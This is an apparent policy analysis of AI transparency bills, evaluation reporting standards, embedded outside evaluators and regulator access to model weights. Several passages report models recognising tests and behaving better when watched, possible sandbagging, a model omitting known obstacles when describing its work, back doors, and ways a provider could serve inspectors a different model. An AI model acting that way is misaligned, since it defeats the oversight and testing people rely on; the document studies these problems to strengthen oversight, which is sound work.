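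The bill's evaluation requirements are broader than SB 53's. It names 12 sensitive topics, which include medicine, elections, loans, hiring and education as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Bad medical advice from a chatbot falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but under H.R. 8094 the developer would have to disclose how well the chatbot handles medical questions. It is unclear whether a company that had never tested its model on a topic such as housing decisions would have to start.

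### What the public and the FTC would each see

Each company would post its information on its own website in a form that consumers can understand. The FTC would publish much the same information on a central site in a machine-readable format, so researchers could compare models without searching each company's website. This would improve on Europe, where researchers found some training data summaries almost by accident.

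Companies would also send the FTC some information that the public would not see, such as personal data and details that could compromise a model's cybersecurity. The bill leaves the FTC to decide exactly which information to keep from the public.

The bill would let a company redact material to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, as long as the company briefly identified and justified each redaction. Unlike SB 53, it would not let companies redact trade secrets. The FTC could perhaps treat trade secrets as "sensitive" and keep them off its public site, but if it demanded their publication, a company such as xAI would have a stronger property claim than it has had against California so far.

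Companies could also make the permitted redactions in what they send the FTC. A developer that had found a way around its own safeguards could withhold the details from both the regulator and the public if it could show that this was necessary for security. This defeats much of the purpose of a confidential channel. Unlike SB 53, the bill also does not require the company to keep an unredacted copy.

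### Companies that build on another model

A company that builds its own model on a covered one would have to link to the original developer's disclosures and describe any significant changes. Suppose a company called Alder fine-tunes Larch's model on two million marked essays to make a writing tutor. Alder would link to Larch's page, describe the essays and report how the tutor performed in tests. It would not have to describe training data it had never seen, as start-ups might have to under California's AB 2013.

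The arrangement works only if Larch complies. If Larch had published nothing, Alder would have nothing to link to, and the bill does not specify what Alder should do instead.

The bill may also cover very small companies. The threshold of 10 million applies to a model's total users, not to those of each company offering it, so a two-person firm selling a service based on Larch's popular model might be covered. The sponsors say they want to protect small deployers, and the bill would have the FTC give small and new businesses a template, meetings with a technical adviser and one three-month grace period without penalties. This help should be enough for a firm that only has to add a link, but perhaps not for one that has to run new evaluations.

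### The open-source exemption

H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models without defining the term. If the term covers only models whose developers publish the weights, training data and code, the public would lose little from the exemption, because anyone could examine the data directly. If publishing the weights is enough, developers such as DeepSeek could avoid the rules while disclosing very little about their training data.

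The first reading seems more likely. The condition about downloads would apply mainly to models whose weights people can download, so it would have little purpose if the bill exempted all of them. But companies would have good reason to argue for the second, and the FTC would probably have to decide.

For models that qualify, the exemption in H.R. 8094 is broader than the EU's. The EU still requires a training data summary for exempt models and does not exempt models with systemic risk, whereas H.R. 8094 would exempt a fully open model however dangerous it was.

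### The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a similar bill on 24 September 2026. Britt's press release, which Targeted News Service republished, calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act and says the senators have introduced it. It faces the same January deadline as the House bill.

The FTC would enforce this law too, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) lists user data, safeguards and risks as subjects for public disclosure. H.R. 8094 covers all three to some extent.

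In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, the same senators called system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". They wanted companies to keep monitoring their models and to disclose new developments that affect security and users' safety. Food companies list the same nutrients in the same units, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests and layouts for system cards. The FTC's central site under H.R. 8094 could make models easier to compare. However, the bill also tells the FTC to let companies comply through their system cards, so the FTC would need to require common measures.

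### Disclosing how AI helps to build new models

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in model development. H.R. 8094 does not include this disclosure.

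Suppose Larch's current model writes and checks most of the code for its next one. A fault in the current model could then affect its successor without any employee noticing. If the government knew how Larch divided the work between the model and its employees, it could ask for closer human checks before the new model was finished, whereas a system card would come too late for that.

Choosing what to measure would be hard. A company might report that AI wrote 90% of its code, but that figure would not show whether people still decided which experiments to run. A detailed account could also teach rivals how to speed up their research, so the case for giving it to the government is stronger than the case for publishing it.

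### Would the FTC have too much power?

The FTC would decide how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary must be and could change the numerical thresholds. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, a group friendly to the technology industry, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of this, especially when critics accuse the agency of politicization. The condition about risky abilities gives the FTC the most discretion because it has no numerical limit. A company might not realize it met this condition, although the FTC would have to notify it at least 14 days before taking enforcement action.

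Beyer said the sponsors spoke with developers many times while drafting the bill and tried to minimise their objections. TechNet, an industry group, said its members support federal transparency rules that build trust and speed up innovation, but its statement stopped short of endorsing this bill.

I think giving the FTC some discretion is better than leaving the details vague. xAI complained that it could not tell how long a summary AB 2013 required. The FTC could answer such questions before anyone faced a penalty, and it would have to invite public comment on its draft rules. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by defining the risky abilities more precisely.

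Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objects that the bill seems designed more to create lawsuits than transparency. The bill gives nobody a new right to sue, but its sponsors say that artists and other creators would benefit from knowing more about training data. Levine is probably right that some creators would use the information in court.

### What would happen to state laws?

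H.R. 8094 does not mention state laws. Unless Congress specifies otherwise, a federal law generally overrides state laws only where they conflict with it. Developers asked for a single set of rules, but they could probably comply with both this bill and California's laws, so the bill would probably give them one more set to follow.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework must override state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. For now, the state laws on frontier models are similar enough that the extra cost is probably modest. It could grow if more states add their own requirements, as Illinois did by requiring a yearly audit.

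Some proposals offer federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined transparency for frontier models with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care. But not all developers want the broadest override. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt". He wanted Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risks.

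If Congress added a broad override of state law to H.R. 8094, the public could lose more than it gained. Developers would no longer have to report serious incidents to California, follow their own safety frameworks or undergo audits in Illinois, and the bill would not replace any of these duties. A narrower override could apply only to models covered by the federal law, and only to state rules about the same information, such as AB 2013's topics on training data. This would remove the duplication and leave the other protections in place.

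### Disclosure without safety standards

A company could publish poor test results, release the model anyway and still comply with H.R. 8094. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the bill in March, and its spokesman Chris MacKenzie told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to compete on safety. By September ARI was asking for much more. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI and 19 other organisations wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also wanted independent audits to be compulsory and states to remain free to go further than Congress.

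These positions are compatible, because ARI can support disclosure without thinking it is enough. But the letter's criticism applies to H.R. 8094, which does not even require companies to publish a safety framework. Jacobs presents the bill as a beginning, calling transparency "the first step" toward finding and addressing harm.

Congress is also considering laws that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senate negotiators are debating whether companies should have to show that they are taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing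 catastrophe*. If that became law, regulators could use published test results as evidence of whether a company had known about a danger and done enough to prevent it.

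## Making published evaluations checkable

SB 53 lets developers report only summaries of their risk assessments, and H.R. 8094 would let them choose many of their own benchmarks. A developer can therefore publish a true result that readers have no way to judge.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report with access to unpublished material from Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, which someone with only the report would probably have missed. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of later evidence, including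 its own tests.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

Suppose Larch, the invented developer from the section on state laws, announces that its new model scored 60% on a set of virology questions.

A reader first needs to know which version Larch tested, because refusal rates can vary widely between versions of the same model, and a report could present any of them as "the model's refusal rate". In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined several versions of OpenAI's model that had the same core but different safeguards. In one test, it asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version with its separate safety filters switched off refused 2.1% of the requests, and a version with no biological safeguards refused none. The versions with full production safeguards refused every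 request.

The scoring method can matter as much. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores. If Larch's model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 60% this way, but 36% if refusals count as wrong answers. The 60% is a better guide to what the model knows, but the 36% better reflects how much help an ordinary user would get.

Testers also have to draw out a model's abilities, for instance by giving it search tools, more time or better instructions. A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe if testers made little effort to do this, so Larch should explain what it tried.

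A comparison with people helps readers interpret a score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. Without that baseline, readers might think 61% was mediocre. They would also want to know who the experts were, how long they had and whether they could look things up.

Finally, readers need to know about tests that Larch ran but did not report. If it ran twelve and published the eight most reassuring, readers could get a false overall picture even if every published result was accurate. Medical researchers register trials in advance partly to expose such omissions.

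### How one good score can mislead

Suppose that each time a model takes a 100-question test, it has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its scores will average 50%, but luck will typically move a single score about five points up or down. Larch runs the test once under each of ten settings that don't affect the model's underlying accuracy. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 58% and the lowest about 42%. Larch could put the highest score in an advertisement and the lowest in a safety report, and both would be genuine results.

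The average of all ten runs would typically be within about 1.6 points of the true figure, so Larch would inform readers much better by publishing that average, the number of runs and the spread.

When the settings do affect the score, the highest score may be the right one to report for a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker would also look for the best setting. But Larch should repeat the test with that setting before publishing, since part of the first high score was probably luck.

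SecureBio's virology results show that even careful testers can face this choice. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times on each model. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored roughly 58%, so the improvement was between one and four points, depending on the version. The new model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. SecureBio described the changes as mixed, but a reader who saw only the best virology score would not know that.

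### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat a test is meant to measure, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other baselines performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote examples of reporting they consider exemplary. A developer can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to grade a system card.

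*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports that leading developers had published that spring, before the standard existed. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three gave few examples of test questions and little detail about the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out the models' abilities. Several developers already gave more detail to government AI institutes than to the public, so some of the gaps reflect a choice to withhold information from the public. One reason for that choice is that some test material is hazardous.

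Readers can use STREAM to check whether a report contains enough information to assess a test, but not whether its figures are true. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same limit. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so it is less useful for tests of whether a model deceives its users. Governments have begun work on broader guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an international network of state AI institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026.

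### What outsiders can verify about GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the day OpenAI released the model, and covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It has a change log, which should help readers notice later corrections. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI rated both models "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biological and chemical abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such ratings, so readers can be fairly confident that the dangers are at least as great as OpenAI stated.

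The biological results are the easiest to check, because SecureBio used its own methods and published its findings on 2 December. It received the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later, including that one version refused only 2.1% of requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, even with the filters off, so outside testing changed the model before release. Other researchers can run public benchmarks on the released model, but they cannot repeat SecureBio's work on versions without safeguards.

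Some of OpenAI's own tests are even harder for outsiders to check. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI based it on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't repeat the test. The sample is also very small. On an ordinary right-or-wrong test of that length, a score of 14 out of 21 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 45% to 83%. OpenAI does call the test exploratory.

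The results on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, are also hard to verify. OpenAI reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Users can look for that fault themselves, but they cannot rerun tests that depend on OpenAI's internal systems. However, the card includes findings by the UK's AI Security Institute.

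### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being evaluated. This makes the alignment results less reliable, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80% of the tests, they will measure 2%. The new model will look much safer even though both fail equally often in real use.

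Mowshowitz argues on similar grounds that when a more test-aware model gets the same alignment scores as its predecessor, the developer is probably losing ground. This is plausible but hard to establish, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. A system card would be more informative if the developer gave separate results for tests the model appeared to recognise and those it did not. Even then, testers can easily count only the cases where the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests without mentioning them, so such counts are probably too low.

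Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biological tests, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might be the reason, though the fall could equally be ordinary variation.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise as tests by basing them on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Outsiders cannot repeat such a test without access to the company's records.

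### How much access do outside evaluators get?

Evaluators who work inside a company can see such records and study a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the July hack of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Until recently, evaluators worked under tighter terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers, which required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain the conditions of their work.

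In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). These staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

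OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work.

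| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | Mainly models intended for release, with deeper access where needed | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto by Anthropic | Sensitive information, through redactions |
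| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on four agreed questions | Two public reports | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with Transluce in editorial control | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a safety test had been skipped and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could report the refusal but perhaps not the skipped test.

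In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

### Are the evaluators independent?

When evaluators see evidence that the public cannot, readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to admit several organisations and let them disclose disagreements. They also say evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot.

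The Forum also has a detailed standard for independence, AEF-1, which SecureBio and Transluce use. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers. The standard also cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to be lenient in the hope of being invited back. These gaps are serious, especially while developers choose who evaluates them. Still, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and received much deeper access in October, so a critical review does not always end the relationship.

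### What redaction leaves for the public

The first test of these arrangements was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

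METR's access to Anthropic's private report gave the public some information that it could not have got from Anthropic's public statement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic was less certain and considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

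In November, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted copy, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

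## Letting a regulator examine weights without publishing them

Embedded evaluators can see a developer's private evidence, but everyone else has to trust the evaluators' account of it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the same evidence and also examine the model itself, while keeping the weights secret. The European Union has been able to demand access to weights since August 2026. The American and British governments still rely mainly on developers' consent.

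### Four ways to give an examiner access

The table starts with the option that exposes the weights least.

| Option | Who holds the weights | What an examiner gains over documents and ordinary use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special interface | Developer only | Can test versions without safeguards and see how likely the model was to give other answers | Must trust that the interface leads to the right model |
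| Inspection on the developer's machines | Developer only | Can study and alter the model's internals and check which file the servers run | The developer may watch the tests |
| Escrow | Developer and a trusted third party | Can return to the exact version after an incident, even if the developer has deleted it | Thieves have a second target |
| State copy | Developer and a government agency | Can run secret tests for as long as necessary | Thieves have a second target, and the state needs expensive hardware |

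Most outside testers get less than any of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as black-box access, in which testers send a model questions and see its answers but not its internal workings.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how a special interface can offer more. The developer can switch off the safeguards, or report how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model answers a question about growing a virus wrongly, but the interface shows a 45% chance of the right answer. Someone who asked five times would have about a 95% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A tester who saw only the wrong answer would not know this. These probabilities can also help an outsider work out a model's size and design, so developers have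 some reason to withhold them.

A developer could let a regulator inspect the weights on the developer's own machines in a clean room, an isolated environment for studying sensitive material. An escrow agent could also keep an encrypted copy of the weights offline, with the agent and the regulator each holding half of the key. Neither could open the copy alone, and the developer could not block an investigation by refusing to help.

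### What the weights can reveal

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists several techniques that require access to a model's internals. An examiner can compare the weights of two versions, study a model's internal activity as it runs, or look for back doors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. If a developer called a new release a minor update, an examiner could measure how much of the model had changed. An examiner might also find signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

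Fine-tuning is probably the most useful of the extra tests. An examiner can train away a model's refusals in a controlled setting to find out what a thief could do with the weights.

Nobody can yet read a large model's weights as a programmer reads code. The weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can link some patterns of activity to particular concepts, but they cannot list everything the model might do. An examiner may therefore find strong evidence of a back door, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that none exists. Comparing versions of a model has limits too, because a small change in the weights can change its behaviour a lot.

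### Recording which model the examiner tested

Examining a model is of little use if the developer then releases a different one. A hash commitment can expose some of these substitutions without giving the regulator a copy of the weights.

Before testing begins, Larch runs the file containing its weights through SHA-256, a common hash function that turns any file into a 64-character fingerprint. Larch gives the fingerprint to the regulator, and the examiner tests the model. Six months later, the examiner visits Larch's data centre and runs the same function on the file that a server has loaded. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a completely different fingerprint, so if the two match, the examiner can be practically certain that the files are identical.

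A plain fingerprint can reveal information about the model. A rival that suspected Larch had merely renamed an open-weight model could fingerprint the open model and compare the two. Larch can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation and giving the number only to the examiner. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out the two properties that such a commitment needs. Outsiders must learn nothing about the model from it, and the developer must be unable to pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

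Larch should also have to record the fingerprint before it sees the test questions. Otherwise it could train the model to do well on those particular questions and then record the fingerprint, which would still match the model being tested.

A match proves only that two files are the same, not that the tests were good or that the model is safe. It also does not cover the filters, instructions and tools around the weights, which can affect what the model refuses to do.

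### Compressed and substituted models

Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. They store each weight less precisely, so that 0.1372 and 0.1418 might both become 0.14. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but its fingerprint is entirely different. An examiner who finds a mismatch cannot tell from the fingerprint alone whether the company compressed the tested model or replaced it.

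The examiner could try to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded all the information this requires. They then tried to recreate files from four of the collections. For one common type of compressed file, they could not reproduce any exactly from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files on one kind of processor and five on another.

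These results suggest that poor records are a large part of the problem, and a regulator could require better ones. Liu and Tsai also found a software setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Accepting files that are only close to the expected result would be risky, because their statistical checks failed to detect a carefully targeted change.

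A dishonest developer could also show inspectors one set of weights and serve customers a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether customers could detect this from a model's answers. Text classifiers trying to tell compressed models from the originals were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself did not reveal compression either. A provider could also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

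Unannounced checks of the servers would work better. If Larch had 1,000 servers and 20 of them ran a different model, an examiner who checked 50 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Checking 150 would raise the chance to about 96%. But this would work only if the examiner had a full list of the servers and Larch couldn't swap the files back before the examiner reached those servers.

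Special hardware could make the check continuous. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that can sign a statement of what it has run. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware takes a fingerprint of the weights at start-up and ties every later answer to it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) deals with compression by having the hardware compress the model and record its fingerprint before and after. A customer could then receive evidence linking an answer to the model that passed the audit. Developers would have to adopt this hardware, and Cai and colleagues note that it involves trade-offs between security and performance. A purely mathematical proof of each answer would reveal nothing about the weights, but it takes far too much computation for large models.

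### How gambling and voting regulators check software

Nevada has used similar methods on gambling machines for decades. Manufacturers submit their machines' software, including source code, for approval. State or independent laboratories test it, and inspectors can later compare the software in a casino's machines with the approved version.

In 1989, Nevada regulators found that a company called American Coin had altered video poker machines so that players could not win some of the top jackpots. The company lost its licence. An inspector could detect that kind of alteration by checking a machine's program against a fingerprint of the approved version, without understanding how the alteration worked.

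The regulator's own staff can also misuse their access. Ronald Harris, who tested machines for the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s, used his position to rig some of them. He also used his knowledge of the software to predict the numbers in a keno game. The authorities caught him in 1995 after an Atlantic City casino became suspicious when an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 prize.

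California requires voting machine manufacturers to place their source code in escrow. In 2003, state auditors found that Diebold had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its machines. To establish this, they only had to compare the software the counties were running with what the state had approved, not find a fault in it.

Approved software can have faults too. In 2007, California hired university researchers to examine voting systems already in use, and they found serious security weaknesses in the systems of all three manufacturers whose source code they reviewed. They published their main findings and kept the details that would have helped an attacker confidential. The state then imposed new conditions on the machines.

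These checks would only partly work for AI. Fingerprints work on any file, so a regulator could detect unapproved weights much as California detected unapproved voting software. But the university researchers could read source code and point to the faulty lines, which an examiner cannot do with weights. Gambling regulators can also calculate how often a machine should pay out, but nobody can calculate how often a model will give dangerous help across every possible request.

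### The AI Office's powers

Of the governments discussed here, the European Union has the broadest legal powers over AI models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. If a model poses no systemic risk, the Office can therefore examine it only to settle a question about compliance, even if the model is popular. Article 93 lets the Office order corrections.

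*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Examiners can also change the state of the system while they interact with it. Each request must specify the technical means of access and suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can choose to inspect the model on the developer's machines when that is enough.

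The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the examiners' work. Officials can then keep their test questions secret while using the developer's computers, which removes one of the main reasons for a government to want its own copy of the weights.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they can keep secrets safe and any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert. These rules are stricter than the terms developers use to choose their own evaluators.

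The main doubt is whether the Office will know when to examine a model. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July hack of Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

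The US government mostly gets access to models by agreement with developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. These terms let officials measure dangerous abilities directly but do not give them a right to the weights.

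The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it relies on developers' consent, which proved fragile in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. By mid-October the US government had reportedly dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, but also put them in the middle of a dispute between the two governments.

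President Trump had set out a larger American scheme on 2 June in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when these partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

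The order requires protections against leaks and insider misuse, but it does not specify whether access means an interface or a copy of the weights. Officials finished a more detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

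### Does the American scheme work as licensing?

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, but critics from across the political spectrum think it has had much the same effect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, bases this claim on the sequence of events. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models temporarily. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wider launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the scheme as an involuntary system of approval.

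The administration disputes this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve companies' releases. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop it if it tried.

The legal argument is sound, but a court can stop a demand only if somebody challenges it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company might well delay a launch by two weeks rather than sue the government. The critics are probably right that the scheme has worked as licensing for at least some releases.

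Examining a model and blocking it are separate powers, and a legislature could grant the first without the second. The EU has granted both, since the Commission can order urgent measures that keep a model off the market. Before ordering them, however, it must find evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, and the grounds are public. Under the American framework, a developer has no published rule to cite when it thinks officials have gone too far.

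### The risk of theft

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Suppose the chance of theft from Larch's own data centre is 1% a year. A government copy with equally good security would raise the total chance of theft to about 2% a year, and a copy with a 5% chance of theft would raise it to about 6%.

Governments can fail to protect what they hold. In 2021, the election chief of Mesa County, Colorado, let an outsider copy hard drives containing voting software, and copies of the software appeared online. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attackers may target federal systems if the government gathers sensitive details about many models in one place. A store of several companies' weights would be a far more attractive target than those details.

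Inspection on site avoids most of this risk because the weights never leave the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage the remaining risk with measures other industries already use, such as screening examiners, escorting them and giving them temporary accounts. An examiner could still remember a trade secret from one company and disclose it at the next.

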